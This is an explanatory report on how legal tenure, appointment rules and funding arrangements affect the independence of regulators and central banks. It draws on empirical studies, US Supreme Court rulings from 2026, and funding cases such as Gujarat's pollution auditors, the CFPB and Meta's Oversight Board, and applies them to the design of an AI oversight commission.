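Stronger legal guarantees of independence are most likely to change policy where limits on politicians are moderate. Harmful policies are already hard enough to pursue there that a modest added penalty can end them. Where limits are strong, the guarantees have little to improve. Britain, for example, had low inflation before the Bank of England became independent in the late 1990s, so independence could not lower it much. Where limits are weak, politicians mostly accept the penalty and continue the policy. Zimbabwe's 1995 law gave its central bank a separate budget and made controlling inflation its only goal, but the country later had hyperinflation under Robert Mugabe.

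Acemoglu and colleagues compared inflation before and after major central bank reforms in 52 countries from 1972 to 2005, grouping the countries by how far institutions limited the executive's power. Inflation fell after reform in the 25 countries with middling limits but not in the 19 with strong ones. Among countries that had reformed, the basic estimate for the middling group was a fall of 24 percentage points from the sample's average inflation rate of 58%, which hyperinflations push up a lot. From the median rate of 8%, the same estimate gives a fall of 11 points, which would mean falling prices, so it should not be taken literally for ordinary countries.

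The evidence on countries with weak limits is thinner because the sample left out Africa and the former socialist countries, leaving only eight in that group. In many versions of the analysis, Acemoglu and colleagues could not rule out that reform worked as well in those countries as in the middling group. They also stress that these are all correlations. Governments often adopt central bank independence as part of a larger campaign against inflation, and in Argentina prices had begun to stabilize before the reform.

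The other end of the seesaw seems to be government spending. In the middling group, where reform had reduced inflation, spending rose by about 1% of GDP almost immediately. It did not rise in the other groups. This result is less robust than the one for inflation, but Colombia shows how such a shift can happen. In the 1970s, President Misael Pastrana broadened his support after a disputed election partly by directing the central bank to give easy credit to various firms and sectors. By the 1990s, when President Ernesto Samper needed support after revelations that he had received money from the Cali drug cartel, the central bank was independent, and he relied more on raising public employees' wages and military spending. The bank offset most of the effect on inflation, so the reform still achieved its own goal, although it did not stop the patronage.

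Acemoglu and colleagues placed Turkey in the middle group of countries for limits on executive power, and its inflation fell around the time of its central bank reform. They classified each country by its average limits over three decades, so their method can't show what happens when those limits later weaken. Turkey's central bank dismissals from 2019 on suggest that legal protection stops working when they do.

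### What a political replacement does to the economy

An IMF working paper by Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, examines 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. The researchers first set aside changes that followed the normal rules and drew no news reports of friction or favoritism. All three then independently read the coverage of the remaining cases and removed those caused by a personal scandal. They classified the other 50, or 38% of the total, as politically motivated.

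This procedure catches cases that a count of dismissals would miss. Raghuram Rajan left India's central bank in 2016 when his three-year term ended, but he had faced weeks of public attacks and did not receive the two-year extension given to every governor in the previous two decades. The procedure also requires judgment. The researchers classified the resignation of Turkey's governor in February 2024 as a scandal because a newspaper had accused her father of interfering in the bank. At least one of the five changes of governor there since 2019 therefore counts as routine.

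Political changes made up 48% of all governor changes in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies. Eleven of the 28 central banks had no political changes, while in four emerging markets they made up at least three quarters of the total. Governors who took office after a political change were more often party members at the time (30%, against 4% after routine changes) and less often had a PhD.

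Bolhuis and colleagues compared the two years after a political change of governor with the same period in countries that had no change of governor around that time. They adjusted for recent trends in inflation, growth, exchange rates and interest rates. Short-term interest rates fell after political changes, and inflation and economic growth rose. Routine changes had no comparable effect on interest rates. Forecasters also expected political appointees to respond less to inflation. If expected inflation rose by one percentage point, they expected political appointees to raise interest rates by about 0.49 points, compared with 0.73 for other governors.

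This trade-off is attractive to a government that faces an election soon, because growth rises now and some of the extra inflation comes later. Forecasts of long-term growth didn't improve, which suggests the gain did not last. Forecasts of long-term inflation rose by about one percentage point when the new governor held unorthodox views, such as a willingness to help finance the government, and hardly moved otherwise.

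These estimates come closer to showing cause and effect than the other studies, but they have wide margins of error. A government that replaces its governor might also be planning to spend more, although forecasts of the budget balance did not change. The comparison between orthodox and unorthodox governors is weaker because only 18 political changes brought in an unorthodox governor, and the researchers applied that label using news from the governor's whole term. Governors whose policies turned out badly were therefore probably more likely to be labeled unorthodox.

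Central banks' legal independence scores showed no relation either to the share of governor changes that were political or to how far long-term inflation forecasts exceeded the official target. Forecasts exceeded the target by about one percentage point where most changes of governor were political, and by more than two where nearly all were. But this is a simple comparison of 28 central banks, with no adjustment for other differences between countries. A similar comparison of the regulators Hanretty and Koop studied also shows no relation, and misses the modest effect of legal independence that they found after adjusting for the rule of law.

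### Why the results differ, and what holds up

Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. Hanretty and Koop looked at when heads leave, which statutes can regulate directly through fixed terms and limits on dismissal. Ioannidou and colleagues looked at who gets the job, where most laws leave politicians a lot of freedom. A law can easily change when heads leave without changing the kind of person a government picks.

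The studies also cover different kinds of countries. Hanretty and Koop's are all established West European democracies, where a minister who ignores a statute can usually expect trouble from courts, coalition partners or the press, while the central bank studies include many countries where that is doubtful. Governments may also try harder to get around a central bank's protection because they care more about interest rates than about food safety, but the evidence for this is mixed. Ioannidou and colleagues found the shift toward allies only after central banks had gained control of policy, which supports this explanation. But Hanretty and Koop found that regulators in politically more important fields were no less independent than others.

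A legal score by itself is probably a poor guide to actual independence. The simple correlation is close to zero for West European regulators, governors' political ties, political replacements and the turnover rates in the 1992 data, even though different teams collected these data in different ways.

Legal guarantees probably have a modest effect where other institutions already restrain the government. Hanretty and Koop's result is fragile, but their later study, *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making* (2018), gives it some support. It found that regulators with more formal independence made better decisions, which would be odd if the statutes had no practical effect. Acemoglu and colleagues' results for the middling group also suggest that reform can work, though they can't separate the law's effect from that of the policies that came with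 it.

It is less clear whether legal protection itself pushes governments to appoint more allies. Studies of regulators and of central banks suggest that it does, but governments may also give more protection to the agencies they most want to control.

None of these studies measured independence from industry. A regulator who stayed in office through three governments by never upsetting the firms they oversaw would look independent in Hanretty and Koop's data, and would probably also pass the test for political ties.

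For anyone designing an overseer, the power to appoint deserves as much attention as the power to dismiss. A government that can't fire the head of an agency can still wait for the term to end and appoint a friend. Ioannidou and colleagues suggest giving decisions to committees rather than to one person, so that a government would at least have to win over several people.

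## How much does protection from dismissal achieve?

Removal protection, a rule that an official may be dismissed early only for stated causes, is the best-known legal guarantee of independence. Its effect depends on the other rules about the job and on whether a court will enforce the protection. Two cases that the US Supreme Court decided on the same day in June 2026 show how much both can matter.

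### What each part of tenure prevents

A long term stops a new government from getting a vacancy just by waiting, but on its own it guarantees little. As the Supreme Court explained in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a fixed term without removal protection in US law only limits how long an official can serve. The president can remove the official before the term ends.

Staggered terms prevent one government from replacing a whole board at once. The Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, has seven members with 14-year terms, so one term ends every two years. A president who only waits for terms to end would fill two seats in four years and need eight years to fill a majority. In practice, seats open faster because governors leave early. Lisa Cook, the governor at the center of the 2026 case, first joined the board in 2022 to finish the last two years of another governor's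 term.

An official who wants another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. As Chief Justice John Roberts recalled in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), James Madison proposed in 1789 that the Comptroller of the Treasury serve for a fixed number of years. Madison reasoned that the Comptroller would depend on the Senate, which would have to consent to each new term. A ban on reappointment removes this incentive, but it also means that the official will soon need another job, and the regulated industry may be the most likely employer.

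A rule that allows dismissal only for cause is meant to stop a government from firing an official over policy. It works only if somebody other than the government can decide whether the cause is real and the official can stay in office until then. Turkey's central bank law listed the grounds for dismissal clearly enough, but no court reinstated Çetinkaya as governor.

The rules for choosing a successor determine how much a government gains from a vacancy. A president who alone picks replacements has a reason to force out any incumbent. Protecting an overseer's leaders from dismissal does not protect the overseer itself from abolition. Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States in 1816 with 25 directors. The president appointed only five, and private stockholders chose the rest. President Andrew Jackson, who opposed a national bank he could not control, vetoed the renewal of its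 charter in 1832.

### Independence comes in separate pieces

US agencies that people call independent do not all have the same protections. Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, searched the statutes of US agencies for seven features:

- removal protection for the agency's heads
- a fixed term
- a board or commission instead of a single head
- a required balance between political parties
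- authority to conduct its own lawsuits
- authority to send its budget and its views on legislation directly to Congress
- authority to judge cases

Datla and Revesz found no feature that every supposedly independent agency has, and many ordinary executive agencies have some of the features associated with independence. They therefore place all agencies on a scale from more to less independent. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, has no clause that limits the dismissal of its members. In a separate opinion in *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that the lack of a clause had generally been no obstacle to the agency's independence, and that a federal appeals court had taken the protection for granted.

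Courts have sometimes read removal protection into laws that did not mention it, as the Supreme Court did in *Wiener v. United States* (1958). Datla and Revesz think *Wiener* was a mistake. They argue that no feature of independent agencies reliably comes with any other, so the presence of one is poor evidence that Congress intended the rest. In their view, a president may do anything with an agency that the Constitution permits and no statute forbids. An overseer protected only by custom can lose that protection as soon as a president stops following the custom.

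### The end of removal protection at most US agencies

The constitutional basis for protection from dismissal was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin D. Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), two years into a seven-year term. The FTC enforces competition and consumer protection law. Its statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," and Roosevelt gave no such reason. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It agreed that a president can dismiss purely executive officers, but reasoned that the FTC mainly assisted Congress and the courts and so did not use the president's power. Congress then created one agency after another on this model.

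In March 2025, President Donald Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of misconduct. The dismissal letter said that their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities and that the Constitution allowed him to remove them.

Trump didn't need the dismissals to win control of the commission. The chair, Lina Khan, had already resigned, as chairs customarily do after a change of president. That left two Republicans, two Democrats and a seat for Trump to fill with the Senate's consent. The law allows up to three of the five commissioners to come from one party, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), so a Republican majority was only one confirmation away. At that point the removal clause mostly protected the minority's ability to stay,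 vote against the majority and explain why.

A trial judge reinstated Slaughter, but the Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled six to three that the FTC's removal clause was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Roberts argued for the majority that the Constitution gives the executive power to a single president, who must see that the laws are carried out. Presidents can't do that alone, so they need subordinates, and they can answer for their subordinates' conduct only if they are free to dismiss them. Roberts held that the First Congress accepted this in 1789 and that the Supreme Court confirmed it in *Myers v. United States* (1926). The FTC now administers about 80 statutes, writes binding rules, judges cases itself and sues companies for penalties that can reach billions of dollars. Roberts reasoned that all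 of this is executive power, so the FTC's members are the president's subordinates. He added that voters can hold a government to account only if they know whom to blame.

The dissenters disputed the history, arguing that the House of Representatives in 1789 debated only whether a president could dismiss officers at all, not whether Congress could limit that power. Roll Call's *Supreme Court stops Trump firing of Fed board member* (2026) reported that Justice Sonia Sotomayor also argued that Congress had spent nearly a century giving agencies vast powers on the assumption that they would have some independence.

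Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, raised a related worry. Congress might never have given these agencies so much power to write rules and judge disputes if it had known that presidents would control them. In earlier cases the Supreme Court struck out the removal clause and left the rest of the agency intact. If it continues to do so, the White House will control the powers that Congress gave the agencies. A business that has fallen out of favor with the president could then face several agencies acting on the president's wishes.

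The ruling reaches far beyond the FTC. Roll Call lists the Federal Election Commission and the Federal Communications Commission among the bodies it affects. Trump had also fired Democratic members of agencies that deal with job discrimination and unsafe products, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). But the majority left the Fed out of its ruling and did not decide whether Congress may protect the judges of specialized courts such as the Tax Court. It also accepted that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work, for example by investigating and reporting, as long as they exercise no executive power.

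### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

Trump tried to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook in August 2025, the first time in the Fed's 111-year history that a president had tried to dismiss a governor. Her term runs until 2038, and the law allows removal only "for cause." Trump cited an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed, which she denies. A trial judge ordered that she stay in office during her lawsuit, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order.

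The government argued that courts cannot review a president's finding of cause, that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness is cause, and that a court cannot keep a dismissed governor in office during a lawsuit. Roberts, writing for five of the nine justices, rejected all three arguments because accepting any one of them would in effect let presidents fire governors at will.

The decision rests on a narrower ground, that Trump had not given Cook an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. An exchange of documents could be enough to meet this requirement. The justices did not define cause, but they required it to meet a "substantial threshold," which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. A court should ask whether the accusation shows that the governor is unfit or is just a way to get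 a "more congenial" replacement. But the justices declined to adopt Cook's definition, under which private conduct before taking office could never count as cause.

| | FTC | Fed Board of Governors |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 5 | 7 |
| Term | 7 years, staggered | 14 years, staggered |
| Terms that end in four years | About 3 | 2 |
| Grounds for removal in the statute | Inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance | Cause |
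| Position since June 29, 2026 | The president can dismiss members at will | The president must give notice and a chance to respond, and courts can review the cause |

Roberts justified treating the Fed differently mainly by history. The First and Second Banks of the United States influenced monetary policy in the early republic, and presidents did not control them. Alexander Hamilton had warned that even a suspicion of political control would ruin such a bank's credit. The Fed also sets its own budget, and representatives of its privately owned regional banks share in its decisions.

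Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the early banks had no sovereign power, did not officially set monetary policy and did not regulate other banks, whereas the Fed's board regulates much of the economy. The objection has some force, but the majority answered that these details matter less than the principle that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy. Much of the case for that principle is that elected leaders favor short-term gains over long-term stability. The same argument could be made for protecting many regulators, including one that might delay a profitable AI model. But Roberts tied the exception to a tradition of central banking that dates from the founding, and no other regulator has that history.

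The Fed's protection is more secure than a five-to-four vote suggests. The government did not dispute that the protection was constitutional, and Thomas was the only justice who did. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who also dissented, thought the majority should not have discussed the question in an emergency ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) nonetheless treats the protection's constitutionality as settled.

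### How a president can wear down a protected official

Cook's case also shows how much pressure a president can apply without completing a dismissal. Trump had repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, and her removal would let him name a more amenable governor, as the Associated Press' *What the Supreme Court’s ruling in the Cook case means* (2026) pointed out. On August 20, 2025, William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter accusing Cook of claiming two homes as her principal residence. Less than 30 minutes later, Trump called on her to resign, and five days later he announced her dismissal.

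Pulte also asked the Justice Department to open a criminal investigation. Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed's Cook* reports that there was no sign of one moving forward by the time of the Supreme Court's decision. Making such an accusation takes little effort, but the official has to hire lawyers and defend their reputation until it is resolved.

The justices had made clear that Trump could try again, and on the day of the ruling he promised to do so. In August 2026 the White House demanded a response from Cook, according to ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026). In October Trump set up a committee to investigate her and ordered her to answer its questions at a White House hearing on November 5, PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reported. Her lawyers called the committee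 "demonstrably biased." In mid-November she declined to appear, and her lawyers called the process unfair and its outcome predetermined, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The administration has now set the hearing for December 14, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

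If Cook takes part, she gives some legitimacy to a panel chosen by the man who has already tried to fire her. If she stays away, the administration can argue that she passed up her chance to respond. A new dismissal would go back to the courts, which would have to decide what cause means. The notice requirement makes a president slow down and state a case, but it doesn't require a neutral judge to hear that case before the dismissal.

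So far, the protection has worked in the basic sense that Cook still has her seat more than 15 months after Trump announced her dismissal. Çetinkaya lost his post at once, and Slaughter was out of office during most of her lawsuit. The clearest difference is that American courts kept Cook in place during her lawsuit. If they had offered only back pay at the end, a president could have had his own choice in the seat for years at the cost of one governor's salary.

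It is harder to know how the pressure affects decisions. Roberts wrote that if any alleged misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, governors would know it, and this would affect what they say and how they vote. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened at the Fed, because a governor who votes for lower rates may simply think that rates are too high. Other officials could also see what happened to Cook and leave before anyone accuses them. A removal clause does not protect an official who resigns under pressure, as many heads of European regulators have done.

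### What an AI commission could still have

A new federal commission that licensed AI models, wrote binding safety rules or fined developers would exercise executive power, much as the FTC does. After *Slaughter*, its members almost certainly could not have protection from dismissal. This applies to proposals for an independent commission, such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's.

Congress could still give commissioners fixed and staggered terms, require the Senate's consent and limit the number from one party. The justices struck down none of these rules in *Slaughter*, but most lose much of their value without removal protection. Staggered terms do not slow down a president who can dismiss every commissioner at once. A limit on members from one party prevents a president from filling the board with allies, but it doesn't stop the president from dismissing everybody else. The Senate's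 power to refuse a replacement is probably the most useful of these checks, though a president may be content to leave the seat empty.

Putting the commission inside the Fed probably would not work either, because AI safety has little to do with monetary policy. When the majority upheld the Fed's protection from dismissal, it noted that it was not suggesting that Congress could give the Fed more regulatory powers remote from monetary policy.

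The legally safer option is a body that investigates and reports to Congress but cannot issue orders. Its head could perhaps be protected from dismissal. The body could test models, publish findings and warn of danger, but a legal power to force developers to hand over models might bring it too close to executive power. Congress could therefore create a weak overseer with a protected head, a strong one whose head the president can fire, or both. If it created both, the protected body could publicly criticize the other. That would make it more visible if the stronger body quietly eased its oversight, although a president could ignore the criticism.

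### State law, trusts and contracts

The ruling in *Slaughter* concerns the federal president, so it does not stop a state from protecting its own AI regulator. State constitutions determine how much control a governor has, and state courts have long dealt with officials who can be dismissed only for cause. In 1893, for example, Minnesota's highest court said that courts decide whether the cause is sufficient, and traced the rule to an English case of 1615. Some state overseers are protected by election instead. Voters choose the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so a governor cannot simply replace them.

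State law can protect an official from dismissal by the governor, but Congress can override state law within its constitutional powers. A developer that dislikes a well-protected state regulator therefore has a reason to lobby in Washington, where a single federal statute could remove the regulator's authority.

Private documents can also protect overseers from dismissal. A trust deed can fix how long trustees serve, who may remove them and who picks their successors, and the constitutional limit on protecting officials does not apply because trustees hold no government power. Anthropic's own arrangements, for example, set its trustees' terms, rather than a statute. The deed's amendment clause matters most, because if the company or its shareholders can rewrite the deed without the trustees' consent, they can change the rules and then remove a troublesome trustee. Someone with the legal right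 to sue must also be willing to enforce the deed.

A contract offers less protection. Suppose a developer hires an independent verification organization for five years and agrees to end the contract only for a serious breach. If the developer ends it anyway, a court will usually award money rather than force the two to keep working together. Humphrey's estate got money in 1935, and the government wanted to leave Cook with the same remedy. A large developer may be willing to pay to get rid of a strict verifier. Lawmakers could strengthen the protection by forbidding developers to change verifiers midterm without a regulator's approval. But if the regulator is a federal agency, a president can fire the person who decides.

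### Protecting the wrong people

Tenure also protects bad overseers, and Humphrey is an awkward example for advocates of independence. As Gorsuch recounted, he owed his FTC job largely to his loyalty to the Republican Party, and he had close ties to lumber companies that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. He had called the commission "an instrument of oppression and disturbance and injury." Roosevelt wanted firmer regulation and a commissioner who would support his economic reforms, but the decision that defined independence for ninety years went against him.

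Datla and Revesz note that by the 1960s it was clear that independent agencies suffered from capture and poor decisions just as executive agencies did. Reformers then proposed more presidential influence as the remedy. Removal clauses do little against capture because they are designed to address misconduct, and a captured official may be honest and hardworking but consistently too lenient.

At-will dismissal is a remedy only if the president wants stricter oversight than the official provides. If the industry has won over the president, as Stigler's theory would predict, at-will dismissal gives the industry a quick way to remove an official who resists. Roberts's argument that voters will punish a president for bad regulation is also weaker for AI than for most subjects, because voters cannot see a risk that nobody has reported. For AI overseers, the greater danger is probably too little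 protection from dismissal, though the evidence that protection improves decisions is modest.

A statute can limit the harm from a bad appointment. A single term of six or seven years outlasts most governments without keeping a poor choice in office for a generation, as the Fed's 14-year terms could. The statute can also define neglect of duty to include persistent failure to act on known dangers. The Office of Thrift Supervision's leniency toward Washington Mutual might have met that test. A hostile government could use such a clause as a pretext for dismissal, so a court must be able to review the evidence while the official stays in office.

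Protection from a president also doesn't free an agency from politics. Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that it often makes the agency more subservient to Congress. He had a point about agencies that depend on Congress for funding. The Fed is in a stronger position partly because its governors have tenure and it sets its own budget.

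## Does it matter who pays the overseer?

A government that can't fire a regulator's head may still be able to cut the agency's staff, and a company that hires its own overseer can hire a different one next year. Money matters most when the organization under scrutiny both pays the overseer and picks it. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India. But secure funding isn't enough. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had one of the best-protected budgets in Washington, but its own acting director decided not to request the money.

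### Five ways to pay

| Source of money | Who can reduce it | Pressure it invites | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriations | The legislature, every year | Cuts or conditions after an unpopular decision | Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Fees on the industry | Large firms, if they can leave or bargain over the terms | Leniency toward the biggest payers | Drug reviews at the Food and Drug Administration |
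| The overseer's own revenue | Hardly anyone in a normal year | Little, which also makes a bad overseer hard to correct | Federal Reserve |
| Endowment or trust | Whoever is expected to refill it | Caution as the balance runs down | Meta's Oversight Board |
| Payment by the client | The client, by hiring someone else | Favorable reports | Company auditors |

These categories don't distinguish between where an overseer's money comes from and who controls it. Fees on the securities industry cover the Securities and Exchange Commission's budget, but Congress decides each year how much the agency may spend. Congress can also restrict the agency's work without cutting its budget. In the budget law for 2016, Congress barred the agency from using any of its money to finish a rule on disclosing companies' political spending.

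Few overseers can fund themselves as the Federal Reserve does, because few own a large stock of interest-bearing bonds. A large enough endowment could give any overseer similar security, but at a 4% annual payout, a body that spends $30 million a year needs $750 million up front. Founders usually provide only a few years' funding, so the overseer later has to ask for more.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

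Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required yearly pollution audits of its riskier plants since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to take readings three times a year and report them to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors who filed false reports could lose certification, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But the regulator considered the reports useless, probably because plants paid too little for honest audits. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while an honest audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

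Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants in two regions that had to submit this kind of audit. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
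- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

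The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers re-checked some of these plants too, without warning their auditors, to find out how honest the ordinary reports were.

The auditors were not honest. Under the old system, they reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust in boiler smoke, but 59% of the re-checks were over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean, compared with only 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings wrongly showed a plant within the limit.

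The new system cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants that had not chosen it, so the improvement did not come from attracting better auditors. Some cheating continued, since auditors in the new system still reported 39% of dust readings just under the limit, against 14% in the re-checks.

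About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the group with the new audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The reduction also came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

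The dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest report. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity more than 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest audits would probably have changed much less if the regulator had not already been willing to punish polluters.

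We can't tell from the experiment which of the four changes caused the improvement, because every plant in the new system got all four. A plant that can't choose its auditor can't shop for a lenient one, but an auditor who expects no re-check might still take a bribe. Higher pay without monitoring would give auditors no added reason to report accurately. Duflo and colleagues therefore expect the changes to work much better together than separately, which seems right, but the experiment didn't test it. There is some evidence that the bonuses for accuracy mattered. Reported pollution at the plants with new audits had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. That comparison was not randomized, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused the jump.

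The central pool in Gujarat also held money that the researchers had raised for the study. A permanent system would need a levy on the plants or public money, and somebody could cut either one. The two-year study may also have been too short for plants to find ways to influence the re-checkers.

A similar problem appears in other markets, though the evidence comes from less clean tests. Credit rating agencies mostly charge the companies whose debt they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared one such agency with a rival paid by investors. The gap between their ratings of the same companies was wider when the agency paid by the rated companies had more business at stake.

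### What happens when an industry funds its regulator

An industry-wide fee should be safer than direct payment, because no single firm hires the regulator. It works less well when some firms pay much more than others. Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, studied the fees US banks pay their federal regulators. The fee rate changes at certain bank sizes, so otherwise similar banks can pay different amounts. Kisin and Manela found that regulators were more lenient toward the banks that paid higher fees.

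The Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the savings banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone supplied more than a tenth of its revenue. A bank that could switch regulators by changing its charter had even more leverage. The office therefore had a motive not to act on the deficiencies its examiners found, though this doesn't prove that money explains its failure to do so.

Seru's *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* describes a comparison of federal and state supervisors, who take turns examining the same US banks under a fixed rotation. Federal supervisors downgraded the banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors. State supervisors depend more on fees from the banks they examine, which might explain some of the difference. But they also have more reason to worry about local jobs and lending, and some have fewer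 staff, so the gap can't be attributed to funding alone.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raises a different problem. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees when they apply for approval, and in return the agency has accepted deadlines for its decisions. The fees now cover most of the cost of drug reviews. The fee itself gives reviewers little reason to favor anyone, because a company pays whether or not the agency approves its drug and can't take its application to a rival American regulator. The pressure comes through the terms, since the law that authorizes the fees expires every five years and the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal.

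Reviews became much faster after 1992, but researchers disagree about whether they also became worse. In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. Economists who compared the periods before and after 1992 found no clear rise in the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons. Deadlines may push reviewers to decide too soon in some cases, but patients also gain when a useful drug arrives a year earlier. The result is therefore hard to call capture under the test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, which Carpenter co-edited, because that test requires a shift away from the public interest.

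The FDA's experience suggests that lawmakers should worry less about whether an industry funds its regulator than about what the industry gets to negotiate in return. A fixed levy that firms cannot renegotiate would be safer than a fee that comes with promises about how quickly the regulator will review their products.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) after the 2008 financial crisis to police mortgages, credit cards and other consumer lending. To protect it from the banking lobby, Congress kept it out of the yearly appropriations process. Instead, the Federal Reserve must transfer to the bureau each quarter the amount the bureau's director finds "reasonably necessary," up to a legal cap. The money comes from the "combined earnings" of the Federal Reserve System. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024.

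But the law left the funding request to the director, and since a Supreme Court ruling in 2020 the president has been able to dismiss the director at will. In February 2025 Russell Vought, President Trump's budget director, also became the bureau's acting director. The bureau stopped supervising and examining financial firms that month, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Requests $145 Million in Funding After Court Order*, and Vought later spoke of closing it within months. In March, in a case brought by the employees' union, Judge Amy Berman Jackson barred the administration from firing more than 1,400 employees. Although the bureau's funding is outside the yearly budget, Congress then cut the cap on it to $445 million, from $785.4 million in 2024, as American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* (2026) reports.

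In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, argued that "combined earnings" means profits. The Federal Reserve had been losing money since September 2022, so on this reading it had no earnings to transfer and Vought could not lawfully request any. The bureau told the court that its money might run out.

Jackson ruled on December 30 that earnings meant everything the Federal Reserve takes in, and that refusing to ask for money violated her earlier order. She noted that the transfers had worked smoothly since 2011, including in the years of losses, according to Banking Dive. She called the new theory a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau (Fortune, 2025). Vought then requested and received $145 million for January through March 2026, though he made clear that he still disagreed, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's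 *CFPB Receives Funding for Continued Operations* (2026). In March a second federal judge, Edward Davila in California, reached the same conclusion in a suit by three nonprofit groups and ordered the bureau to continue requesting funds, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal Judge Rules CFPB Must Continue to Ask Federal Reserve for Funds* (2026).

The funding survived only because employees and outside groups sued and courts acted within weeks. The protections Congress designed in 2010 guarded against a hostile legislature, but a hostile director could still defund the agency by not sending a letter.

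A better statute would make the transfer automatic, under a formula. That would have prevented the dispute over the request, but it would not have saved the bureau's work, because its examinations had stopped nine months before the administration adopted the argument that the money was unlawful. An agency's head can leave it idle even with a full budget, and nobody outside can force it to work vigorously. Funding and control over appointments both have to be secure, as they are at the Federal Reserve.

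### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up an Oversight Board of outside experts to review its decisions about which posts to remove. The Board began taking cases in 2020. Meta pays for it through an irrevocable trust, so the company can't take back money it has already put in. This is unusually strong protection for a body created by the company it checks.

The trust protects only the money already in it. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reported that Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years in 2024. Early in 2026 Meta reduced the funding and was reportedly planning further cuts. In May it added $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028, according to TechYes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026), which cites the newsletter Platformer. Paolo Carozza,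 the Board's co-chair, presented the added money as a renewed commitment in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, and it may be one. But Meta has promised nothing after 2028, and the members know that it will decide whether the Board exists in 2029.

The Board's larger weakness is its limited authority over general policy. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations usually don't. Meta only has to reply to those within 60 days, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta commits additional $13M to keep Oversight Board running through 2028* (2026). The general policies matter far more because they apply to billions of posts. Even with a permanent endowment, the Board couldn't make Meta adopt most of its policy recommendations.

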